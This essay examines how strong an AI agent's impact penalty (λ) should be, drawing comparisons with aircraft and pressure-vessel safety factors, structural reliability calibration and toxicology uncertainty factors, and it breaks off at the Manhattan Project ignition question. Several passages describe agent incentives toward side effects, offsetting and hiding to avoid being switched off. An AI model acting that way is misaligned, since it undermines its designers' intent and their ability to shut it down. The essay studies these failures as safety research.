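# How strong should an AI system's impact penalty be when there are no catastrophes to learn from?

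## Impact penalties, their coefficient and the comparison with safety factors

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The designer writes the rule that assigns the reward. To add an impact penalty, the designer measures how far the agent has moved the world from a reference point, multiplies that measurement by a fixed number called the coefficient, and subtracts the result from the reward. The coefficient is usually written λ, though some papers use μ or β.

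A larger penalty coefficient λ makes an agent more cautious. Choosing λ is like choosing a safety margin in engineering, except that engineers can consult a long history of failures, while AI designers have no such history for the outcomes that matter most.

### Why a designer would penalise impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an example that later papers have often reused. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, and going around it takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer may never finish listing such harms. The paper argues that the problem arises because a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment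 gives everything else a value of zero. The agent may then accept major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

A reward has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*). Designers usually specify what it should not do by hand, patching one bad behaviour at a time, which catches only the side effects that somebody foresaw or saw happen. A reward that differs from what its designers want is called "misspecified". In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) thought that misspecification might be inevitable given how well people can currently write rewards, and asked how to reduce the harm it does.

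Penalising change in general avoids the need to list every harmful side effect. Amodei and colleagues offered two reasons to expect this to work. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one penalty might work for many agents. Second, a disruption is more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

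The second reason holds only on average. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagined an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each unit of waste it releases. The system has an incentive to pick the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the system will either shut the plant down if λ is high or run it at the risk of releasing the toxin if λ is low.

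A very capable agent could do much worse than break a vase. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) pointed out that an agent could meet the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. They hoped that a powerful agent with a simple and even dangerous goal might still be safe if it also had to leave the world roughly as it was.

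### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's objective as its ordinary goal minus a scaled penalty. They also put a ceiling on what the goal could pay and none on the penalty, so that the agent could never buy its way out of a huge impact with a huge success. Lindner and colleagues later gave a formula that covers most of the proposals since:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state), with λ ≥ 0

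The function d measures impact as the deviation from a baseline, which is often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose the baseline, d and λ, and only λ is a single number.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks that illustrate what λ does. In one, the agent must cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be restored, so a ban on all irreversible acts would forbid making the omelette as well as smashing the vase. A penalty with a suitable λ can deter the agent from smashing the vase but still let it make the omelette, because it gains very little from smashing the vase and a lot from breaking the eggs.

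Suppose the short path earns 1.0, the detour earns 0.9, and smashing the vase counts as a deviation of 0.5. The short path is then worth 1.0 − 0.5λ, so the agent takes the detour once λ exceeds 0.2. Suppose also that the omelette earns 1.0, breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.4, and doing nothing earns zero. The agent then cooks as long as λ stays below 2.5. Between 0.2 and 2.5, it spares the vase and still makes the omelette. This interval is the usable range, the values of λ at which the agent does its task and causes no serious harm.

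The range depends on quantities the designer may not know. Suppose that d, for whatever reason, rates the smashed vase at only 0.03. Now the agent spares it only when λ exceeds about 3.3, and by then it has stopped cooking. The usable range is empty. (Even where it exists, finding it safely is hard, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned from the start.)

### Choosing the baseline

λ multiplies a distance from the baseline, so a large λ pulls the agent hard towards whatever the baseline happens to be. The obvious candidates all go wrong somewhere.

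The first is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes on its own, and the agent is penalized for those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can never be restored, so the agent scores higher by taking the dish off the belt.

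Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another, which the literature calls offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will smash if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized at every step. Once it has collected its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

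Turner and colleagues introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for each change and has no reason to undo its work. But comparing only the two resulting states misses delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at that step, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the baseline. So implementations also simulate some steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues described a remaining problem in their 2020 paper. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They recommended going back to a baseline of doing nothing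 from the start of the task, and accepted that the specified reward must then be good enough to discourage the bad kind of offsetting.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. A larger λ gives this agent a stronger incentive to do nothing, so a more cautious setting is no longer a safer one. Any argument for a high λ therefore assumes that the baseline is safe.

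### Measuring the deviation

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the environment, compared with the baseline. It distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, which a simple reversibility test does not.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies the actual reward R and also a set of auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ, which stand for other things the agent might have been asked to do. For each auxiliary reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect over time, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. Then

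PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty is the total change, relative to doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals. A robot that smashes the vase can no longer put flowers in it or carry it to the kitchen, and each lost possibility adds to the penalty. Because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, the penalty is divided by a scale term, which expresses it as a share of everything the agent could have attained after doing nothing. If smashing the vase destroys a tenth of that total, the agent loses 0.1λ of reward.

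The absolute value bars in the formula penalize gains in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals as much as losses. Penalizing gains, even those that make the agent better at helping, discourages it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding leaves it far better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than being off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

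The auxiliary goals need not include the designer's intended goal. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in their small test worlds the agent still tended to preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal. Their explanation is that abilities are correlated, so an act that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

### What the coefficient means

According to Lindner and colleagues, if the penalty coefficient λ is too small, the penalty may do little to prevent side effects, and if it is too large, the penalty blocks changes that the task needs, so the agent becomes less useful or stops acting altogether. This explains the effect of raising or lowering λ, but not what value to choose.

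The most quoted interpretation of λ comes from Turner and colleagues, who wrote that it can be read, "loosely speaking", as "expressing the designer's beliefs about the extent to which R might be misspecified". On this reading, a designer who trusts the reward can keep λ near zero, and one who suspects large omissions should raise it. The reading is loose because λ also depends on the scale of the reward. The same paper proves that if the designer multiplies the reward by some number, the agent's best behaviour stays the same only if she multiplies λ by that number too. A designer who raises the reward for a delivery from 1 point to 100 needs a λ a hundred times larger, even though her beliefs haven't changed. So nobody can infer a designer's confidence from a figure such as λ = 0.67 without also knowing how the reward is scaled.

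Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, found a more exact interpretation of the coefficient in a simplified setting. The agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible true rewards. At each step, a human reveals the true reward with fixed probability p, and the agent pursues it from then on. Before the revelation, the agent does best by maximising the average reward minus a penalty for losing the ability to pursue the possible true rewards. The coefficient on that penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

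In this model, the distribution of possible true rewards represents how wrong the current reward might be, and the coefficient depends only on how soon a correction is expected. Keeping options open is worth more when someone will soon say which option to use. The expected time until correction is a different quantity from the one in the loose reading, and a designer might be able to estimate it. But Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP itself from the model, so a designer cannot use the formula directly in an AUP agent.

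Lindner and colleagues add that, for a suitable λ, an agent penalized for impact behaves just like one with a hard limit on its impact. A designer who knew how much impact was tolerable could work backwards from that limit to λ, but someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

In practice researchers have used simpler rules. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping future tasks possible, and used the highest coefficient that still let it finish its current task. This rule is sensible and requires no knowledge of harm, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether a usable range exists. It finds the top of the range if there is one, and would still return a number if there were none. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists among the limitations of the original AUP that it "offers no principled mechanism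 for selecting λ to meet a desired safety target".

### The engineer's version of the problem

Engineers make a similar choice whenever they decide how much stronger than necessary a part should be. Take a rope that breaks at 5,000 kilograms and carries working loads of up to 1,000. Its capacity, the greatest load it can bear before it fails, is five times the demand, the load it meets in use. The ratio is the safety factor, and here it is five. (Engineers also have a finer measure, the reliability index, which takes account of how much capacity and demand vary.)

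The spare four-fifths of the rope's strength covers what its designer does not know. The rope may have a worn strand, or the load may be heavier than labelled or jerk when the crane stops. The designer adds one general margin instead of listing every such possibility and adding fibre for each. λ serves the same purpose for an agent, whose designer does not know which things, such as a vase, the reward leaves out. The margin makes the rope heavier and more expensive, and it makes the agent less useful.

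Safety factors and the penalty coefficient λ serve a similar purpose but behave differently. A safety factor of five stays the same whether the load is measured in kilograms or pounds, while the value of λ depends on the units of the reward. A rope that is stronger than necessary still lifts the load, at least until its own weight becomes a problem, but an agent with too large a λ does nothing.

An engineer can check a rope's safety factor of five against a failure record, which comes from tests and accidents. She can pull a hundred ropes from the same batch until each one breaks, write down the loads, and read about ropes that broke on building sites. She can then tell whether five is more than enough or dangerously low.

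Turner (2022) argued in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the worst AI risks do not allow designers to learn from failures in this way. People built cars before they added seatbelts, and some died because of the delay, but humanity survived. Extinction risks, he wrote, "cannot be addressed with empirical trial and error", because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. This argument applies only to the worst outcomes. A designer can let an agent smash as many simulated vases as she likes and learn exactly which λ saves them. But she also has to choose λ for an agent that could do far more damage, and she has no failures of that size to learn from.

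## How engineers set their margins: tests, accidents and long use

Engineers can check a safety factor against a failure record, but they have rarely used the record to choose the factor. They learned from tests to destruction how strong a material was and how much its strength varied from piece to piece. From accidents, they learned of loads and kinds of collapse that their calculations had left out. The factor usually came from long use. Structures with about that much margin had stood or flown for years without trouble, and a committee judged that the margin was enough.

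### The aircraft factor of 1.5

An aircraft designer works out the limit load, the greatest load the aircraft is expected to meet in service, and designs the structure to carry 1.5 times that load without breaking. US regulations require this factor for airliners. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen traced the factor's origin in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* because they had met so many engineers who misunderstood it.

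In the early 1920s, designers of military aircraft used different load factors for different manoeuvres, such as pulling out of a dive, and the factor of safety was nominally 2.0. Nobody could yet predict the aerodynamic loads on wings and tails accurately. The US Army Air Corps wrote a factor of 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. The Air Corps wanted a single standard because load factors had until then differed between types of aeroplane. There was also some evidence for 1.5, since aeroplanes whose designs implied that factor were already flying safely.

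Aeroplanes that don't break show that 1.5 was enough for those aeroplanes on those flights, but not whether 1.4 would have been too little. An engineer would need some failures, or a good estimate of how close the survivors came to failing, to find that out. Similarly, an AI designer whose cautious agent has done no harm learns that her λ was high enough for the tasks so far, but not how much lower it could have been.

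According to a popular story, the factor of 1.5 comes from aluminium, whose breaking strength is about one and a half times its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject the story because the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails when it began using the aluminium alloy in question. They also list the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength for other materials of the period. The ratios range from 1.25 to 1.85, but spruce in bending and a common steel are both close to 1.5, so the list supports their case less than they suggest, and less than the dates do.

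The factor covers less than its name implies. Zipay and colleagues say that it allows for loads above the limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed, but not for mistakes in the analysis, bad design, misdrilled holes or variation in the metal. Engineers deal with variation in the metal separately. They break samples of each alloy, derive a design strength statistically from the results, and only then apply the factor of 1.5, which does not depend on those tests.

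Accidents did not set the factor either. The paper lists seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991 after exceeding their limit loads, most of them in storms or severe turbulence. One was a Boeing 707 that met a gust far above its design limit over Gotemba, Japan, in 1966. Other aircraft survived similar loads. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, experienced up to five times the force of gravity, and recovered. These cases show that the margin can help an aircraft survive loads above its limit and that it is sometimes too small, but the factor was 1.5 before all of them and is still 1.5.

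Spacecraft use a factor of 1.4, mainly to save weight. It comes from an Air Force study of the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed space vehicle, which paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but reduced the second factor to 1.0, and added other protections, such as updating the steering software on launch day to keep loads down. In the 1990s, a working group of NASA structural engineers agreed on 1.4 as the agency's minimum, a decision the paper attributes to "consensus judgment".

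Lowering the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight. Zipay and colleagues describe a simple model that can be used to estimate how much this raises the risk of failure. It assumes that loads follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero and that every airframe breaks at exactly the ultimate load, which is the limit load times the factor. If the limit load lies three standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations, which about 3 loads in a million exceed. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, which about 13 in a million exceed, so the cut makes failure about four times as likely. If the limit load lies only two standard deviations out, the same cut raises the chance of failure from about 1.3 in a thousand to 2.6 in a thousand. With either factor, the aircraft in the second case is hundreds of times more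 likely to break than the one in the first.

### Lowering the factor for pressure vessels

The factor for boilers and pressure vessels has changed more than the aircraft factor, and failure data influenced it more. It is the ratio of the steel's tensile strength to the stress that the design code allows. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has published the main US code since 1914. In the foreword to the 1943 edition, ASME said that the rules included a margin for deterioration in service. It also said that it considered "the evidence of experience", but in the interests of manufacturers, who stood to gain from lighter vessels.

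The first reduction seems to have come from a shortage of steel. In *1949 Code Allowables*, a thread on an engineering forum, an engineer replying to jharris3 said the margin was 5 before the Second World War, 4 during it to save steel, 5 again afterwards, and 4 from 1950. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits the figures in jharris3's question. For one common grade of steel, the code allowed 13,750 pounds per square inch in 1943 and 1952 but only 11,000 in 1949, a ratio of exactly 5 to 4. If the account is right, manufacturers built wartime vessels with a thinner margin for reasons unrelated to safety. The service record of those vessels may have made 4 easier to accept in 1950, though that is a guess.

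The next reduction, from 4 to 3.5 in 1999, had a proper technical justification. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) reviewed failure data, fatigue, fracture, fabrication methods, other countries' codes and burst tests, in which engineers raise the pressure in a vessel until it ruptures. This comes closest to the textbook picture, in which engineers consult a failure record and adjust the margin.

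Even so, the main argument was that uncertainty had fallen. According to The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), ASME based its decision on half a century of progress in steelmaking, fracture toughness, welding and inspection. Welds and plates had become more predictable since the 1950s, so a vessel needed less spare strength to cover the bad ones. ASME did not change the separate factor of 1.5 on yield strength or the allowed stresses for metal hot enough to stretch slowly under load. A second report in the Welding Research Council's bulletin considered a factor as low as 1.8 for one class of vessel, introduced in stages with new design and construction requirements.

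Other parts of the code also require more margin where less is known. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, ASME uses a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers, even though a nuclear accident would be far worse. The reason given is that the code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers, so they need more spare metal.

The change to a safety factor of 3.5 raised the allowed stresses by roughly an eighth. A rules board of the State of Indiana expected owners of existing vessels to use the higher figures to justify raising the pressure, or to keep using vessels whose walls had worn thin, and it prohibited both. This makes sense if better steel and welds justified the lower factor, because an old vessel may have neither.

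The pressure-vessel history suggests that a designer who gets better at checking what her reward leaves out has a reason to lower λ without waiting for a catastrophe, just as better inspection gave ASME a reason to accept a margin of 3.5. She would still need to measure how much her uncertainty had shrunk, and ASME had decades of tests for that.

### Why the factor alone does not fix the safety

Engineers put a number on this kind of uncertainty with the reliability index, β. Capacity and demand both vary, so each has a mean and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely its values spread around the mean. If the two vary independently,

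β = (mean capacity − mean demand) / √(σ² of capacity + σ² of demand)

The numerator is the average gap between capacity and demand, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average case and the point at which demand exceeds capacity and the part fails.

A part with a mean capacity of 150 and a mean demand of 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations are 15 for capacity and 20 for demand, the gap between capacity and demand averages 50 and has a standard deviation of √(225 + 400) = 25. The average gap is therefore two standard deviations above zero (β = 2). If capacity and demand are both normally distributed, the part has about a 2.3% chance of failing.

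A second part has the same two means but smaller standard deviations, 6 and 8. Its gap also averages 50, but the gap's standard deviation is 10, so β is 5 and the probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million. Both parts have a safety factor of 1.5, but the first is about 80,000 times more likely to fail. To make the first part as safe as the second without reducing its spread, the engineer would have to raise its mean capacity to 225, which is a safety factor of 2.25.

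Broken specimens matter most for measuring those standard deviations. In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards published many such measurements in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. The strength of a typical reinforced concrete beam had a standard deviation of about 11% of its mean, compared with 18% for glued timber beams. The masonry figures came from full-size walls that laboratories had loaded to failure, with a correction for the difference between a laboratory and a building site.

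Testing specimens reveals much less about the rare extremes. Breaking a hundred beams gives a fair estimate of the standard deviation, but it can't confirm a probability of 3 in 10 million. That figure depends on the normal curve holding far beyond the data. The National Bureau of Standards report calls such probabilities "notional" when the true distributions are unknown, and says that engineers should use them only to compare designs.

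It also shows how much β can depend on the method of calculation. For one steel beam, the simpler methods gave values from 3.97 to 5.26, depending on whether the engineer wrote the failure condition in terms of stress or strength, and as a difference or a ratio. Under the normal curve, the two ends of that range correspond to failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about 500. The team used a more elaborate method that avoids this problem and gave a β of 5.14 for the beam.

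### Fitting the target to buildings that already stand

A reliability index measures how safe a design is on a common scale, but engineers still have to decide how safe the design should be. The National Bureau of Standards team had to make that decision before it could write new load rules for American buildings.

Earlier rules gave no principled way to set a margin. The usual method let designers use a fixed fraction of a material's strength. According to the report, the fractions reflected "the profession's feeling" about how variable each material was. Designers could use two-thirds of the yield strength of steel in many beams, but for timber they could use only a fifth to a quarter of the strength of small, flawless pieces. Some newer codes used separate factors for loads and for strength, but code writers had also chosen these "more or less on the basis of subjective judgment".

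The team took its answer from existing buildings. It calculated β for many kinds of beam, column and wall designed to the rules of the day, and found that the old rules had produced very uneven levels of safety:

| Member and load, under the rules of 1979 | β |
| --- | --- |
| Brick wall, workmanship inspected, weight and occupancy | 7.4 |
| The same wall, workmanship not inspected | 4.7 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, weight and occupancy | 2.8 |
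| Steel beam, weight and occupancy | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Based on results like these, the team chose target values of 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with occupancy or snow, 2.5 when wind was added, and 1.75 for earthquakes. It justified them by noting that the profession generally agreed that current designs were satisfactory in the most common cases.

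The team wanted one simple set of load factors for everyday use, although ideally each design would have its own. For each combination of loads, it compared the strength a member would need to meet the target exactly with the strength a fixed set of factors would give it. It then looked for the factors that minimised the total of the squared differences, giving more weight to more common situations. These weights also relied on judgement, since they were the team's best estimates and were not based on extensive data. The resulting rule for ordinary floors multiplies the building's own weight by 1.2 and the occupancy load by 1.6, because the occupancy load varies more.

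Engineers call this procedure calibration. The team expected the new rules to produce much the same buildings as before, with the unevenness smoothed out. It did not derive the margin from the number of collapses society would tolerate.

Some of the numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. A β of 7.4 would mean that fewer than one brick wall in ten trillion fails, and a β of 1.75 would mean that about 4% of members reach their limit over the report's fifty-year period. The team suspected that the values for wind and earthquake were low partly because the calculation ignored how real members share loads with their neighbours. But it kept the low targets mainly because buildings did not seem to be having problems. It left the wider profession to decide whether to defend or remove the difference between the targets for earthquakes and everyday loads.

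Long use without failure is much stronger evidence for the design rules for floors than for those for earthquakes. Millions of floors carry people and furniture every day, so if the rules for floors were badly wrong, engineers would soon find out. A building in Los Angeles can stand for decades without experiencing the earthquake it was designed for, so its survival shows little about its margin, and a target fitted to such buildings would repeat any mistake in their design. NIST, the Bureau's successor, observed in a retrospective on the report that failures of constructed facilities are rare. This suggests that the codes work well, but it also means that collapses are too few to show on their own whether a β of 3.0 should have been 2.8 or 3.3.

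The lack of catastrophes is only part of an AI designer's problem. The building team set its targets without counting collapses, but it could fit them to thousands of accepted designs and use measurements of strength and load to compare those designs on one scale. Agents with impact penalties have no comparable history of accepted use. It is also unclear whether an AI system has a capacity and a demand that anyone could measure.

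### Failures outside the calculation

A margin protects against the failures its designer has in mind, and sometimes only some of those. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards report, a tower's weight holds it down while the wind pulls up on one side. The weight presses on the base with 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind pulls with 500. The difference, 100, is half of the 200 that the material can withstand, so the tower appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load is 20% higher, it pulls with 600, the difference rises to 200, and the tower cracks. The safety factor against wind was therefore only 1.2. According to the report, engineers attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause. The designer allowed for both the weight and the wind but applied the margin to the net stress instead of the wind load. A large λ has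 the same weakness when d, the measure of impact, hardly registers the harm that matters.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, in a way its designers had not considered. They had treated wind as a steady sideways push and had made the bridge strong enough to resist a much greater push than this wind exerted. But the deck was long, narrow and shallow, and the wind set it twisting. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck so that it drove the motion further, until the deck tore apart. More strength against a sideways push would have done little to prevent this. The bridge needed a deck that was stiffer against twisting or that let the wind through.

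Bridges like Tacoma Narrows failed after a long run of successful designs. Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, compared the Tacoma Narrows collapse with three earlier disasters, at the River Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879 and Quebec in 1907. The failures came roughly thirty years apart and had similar histories. Engineers introduced a type of bridge cautiously, and when it worked, they built longer or lighter versions. An effect too small to matter in the early bridges, which nobody therefore calculated, grew until it destroyed a later one. Henry Petroski discussed this pattern in *Design Paradigms* (1994) and argued that success makes designers overconfident, and that designers learn where the limits are from failures. The thirty-year interval is based on a handful of cases and may be partly coincidence, but the mechanism is plausible without it. The calculated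 safety factor can stay the same while the danger grows, because it doesn't account for the neglected effect.

Margins can also become less protective when engineers apply them out of habit. Zipay and colleagues found engineers using a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test parts of a spacecraft. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers had agreed to accept 2.0 for modifications to payloads that had already passed full strength tests. People across the Shuttle and Space Station programmes then came to treat it as a general rule for untested structures. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor can't make up for a designer's misunderstanding of how the load travels through the structure. The 1.4 for spacecraft had a similar history, since in the original study it was meant to be used only with the accompanying 1.1.

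### Safety factors or probabilities

Engineers and philosophers disagree about what to conclude from failures like these. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, defended the traditional safety factor. Some causes of failure have usable probabilities, such as a heavier load than expected or a weaker batch of steel, but there are none for an error in the theory of how the structure fails, an unknown way of failing, or a design mistake. A probabilistic calculation tends to leave out this second group, which makes its result look more complete than it is. A safety factor adds strength that can help whatever the cause, so it gives some protection against both groups. Doorn and Hansson still found probabilities useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, and thought the two approaches should be used together.

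Some practising engineers reached a similar view from experience. Muller and Schmid, who reviewed the US Air Force's use of safety factors in the late 1970s, expected reliability methods to spread but thought their use in airframe design might stay limited. They wrote that the safety factor still covered many contingencies and that designers would continue to need one.

Zipay and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this argument. They insist that the aircraft safety factor does not cover bad analysis or bad workmanship, and they regard it as luck if spare strength saves an aircraft with a manufacturing error. But they are discussing what designers may rely on, while Doorn and Hansson are discussing what spare strength can do, and an engineer can refuse to count on the margin to absorb her mistakes and still be glad when it does. The Tacoma Narrows collapse limits the argument more seriously,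 because extra strength protects against an unknown failure only if it is the kind of strength that resists that failure.

The probabilistic designers reply that a single safety factor protects some structures less well than others. The National Bureau of Standards report compares a heavy concrete roof with a much lighter one, designed for the same snow load and the same allowed stresses. Engineers know a roof's own weight precisely, and that is most of the load on the heavy roof. The light roof is more likely to fail because most of its load is snow, which they know less precisely. A designer who looked only at the safety factor would think the two roofs equally safe. Engineers who know which quantities vary most can add strength where it most reduces the risk of failure.

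The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju recommended that aerospace adopt the kind of rule the 1980 team had written for buildings, which they described as a combination of the two approaches. The designer still multiplies loads and strengths by fixed factors, but doesn't need to calculate probabilities because specialists have already used the statistics to choose those factors.

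Calibration also answers part of Doorn and Hansson's objection. The old building rules gave some protection against errors and surprises that nobody had counted. Probabilistic designers kept much of that protection by fitting their targets to buildings designed under those rules, so they didn't have to estimate how likely those errors and surprises were. This works only as long as new structures fail in much the same ways as the old ones. A new kind of structure has no accepted practice to calibrate against, so the engineer has to decide how much margin to add for what she doesn't know.

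## Margins set where no failure had been seen

Regulators of pesticides and food additives face this problem with every new chemical. They have to decide how much of it people may safely consume before anyone has consumed much, and they can't give volunteers harmful doses to find out. In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed allowing people a hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observed harm in laboratory animals. Regulators still use this rule.

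The physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced a harder problem. Some of them feared that an explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere, and they had no equivalent of an animal test to check this. They relied on nuclear theory instead, and they also arrived at a number they called a safety factor.

### A hundredth of the harmless dose

Toxicologists now call the divisor an uncertainty factor. EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a page from a pesticide information service run by American universities, gives the rule for a safe daily intake, or reference dose:

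reference dose = highest dose without observed effect / uncertainty factor

Suppose experimenters feed three groups of rats a new pesticide every day, at 5, 50 and 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats on 500 develop liver damage and the others look normal, so the highest dose without observed effect is 50. Dividing by ten, in case people are more sensitive than rats, gives 5. Dividing by ten again, in case some people are more sensitive than others, gives 0.5. A 70-kilogram adult may then take in 35 milligrams a day, and a 10-kilogram child 5.

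Regulators divide the dose by a larger number when they know less. If the rats ate the pesticide for only a few months, or the study was weak, regulators may divide by another ten, which lowers the allowed dose to 0.05. According to EXTOXNET, the total factor does not usually exceed 1,000. ASME did much the same when it required more spare metal in boilers that were inspected less often.

Toxicologists were already using the factor of 100 when they suggested splitting it into a ten for differences between species and a ten for differences among people, and they suggested the split only for some uses. Dourson and Stara (1983), who reviewed the history of these factors, list the original reasons for the 100: people differ in sensitivity, experimenters test few animals compared with the number of people who may be exposed, nobody knows exactly how much of a chemical people take in, and chemicals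 in the diet may do more harm together than separately. Some of the explanations for the aircraft factor of 1.5 also came after the factor itself.

An experiment with so few animals can miss a real harm. Suppose a dose of 50 harms one rat in twenty. A group of twenty rats then has about a 36% chance of showing no harm, in which case the experimenters would record 50 as harmless. The result also depends on which doses they tried. In the example, the harm might begin anywhere between 50 and 500, or at 50 or below if the rats given that dose showed no harm by chance. Some of the hundredfold margin therefore covers errors in the animal experiment rather than differences between rats and people.

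Small animals usually clear a chemical from the body faster for their weight than large ones, and a common rule of thumb is that tolerable doses scale with the body's surface area instead of its weight. By that rule, a 70-kilogram person is about six times as sensitive, per kilogram, as a 350-gram rat and about thirteen times as sensitive as a 30-gram mouse. The factor of ten for the difference between species is therefore roughly the right size, though it covers rats with a little room to spare but falls short for mice. Individual chemicals can depart much further from this rule. Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in children whose mothers took ordinary doses, while pregnant rats and mice given far larger doses mostly had normal young.

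The factor of ten for differences between people is harder to check, because it is supposed to protect the few who are most sensitive. In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) disputed the common belief that both tens are worst cases and that multiplying them must give a very cautious answer. Drawing on the history of the factors, they argued that toxicologists had meant them to be adequate for typical chemicals, not the worst ones. They also pointed out that a factor can only be too large or too small relative to some stated level of protection, and that nobody can tell whether the allowed doses achieve the level regulators want. This seems right, since ordinary health statistics would not reveal a pesticide that made one extra person in 100,000 ill at its allowed dose.

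The later data suggest that the factor of 100 is about the right order of magnitude, but they don't show that it is safe for every chemical. Regulators could get that close only because they had a kind of failure record. The rats given 500 milligrams suffered liver damage, and without that result the experimenters would not have known where the danger began. Toxicologists do without human failures by causing failures in animals, and the factor of 100 allows for the differences between animals and people.

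### A safety factor for the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this extremely unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out the chain reaction by experiment before they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

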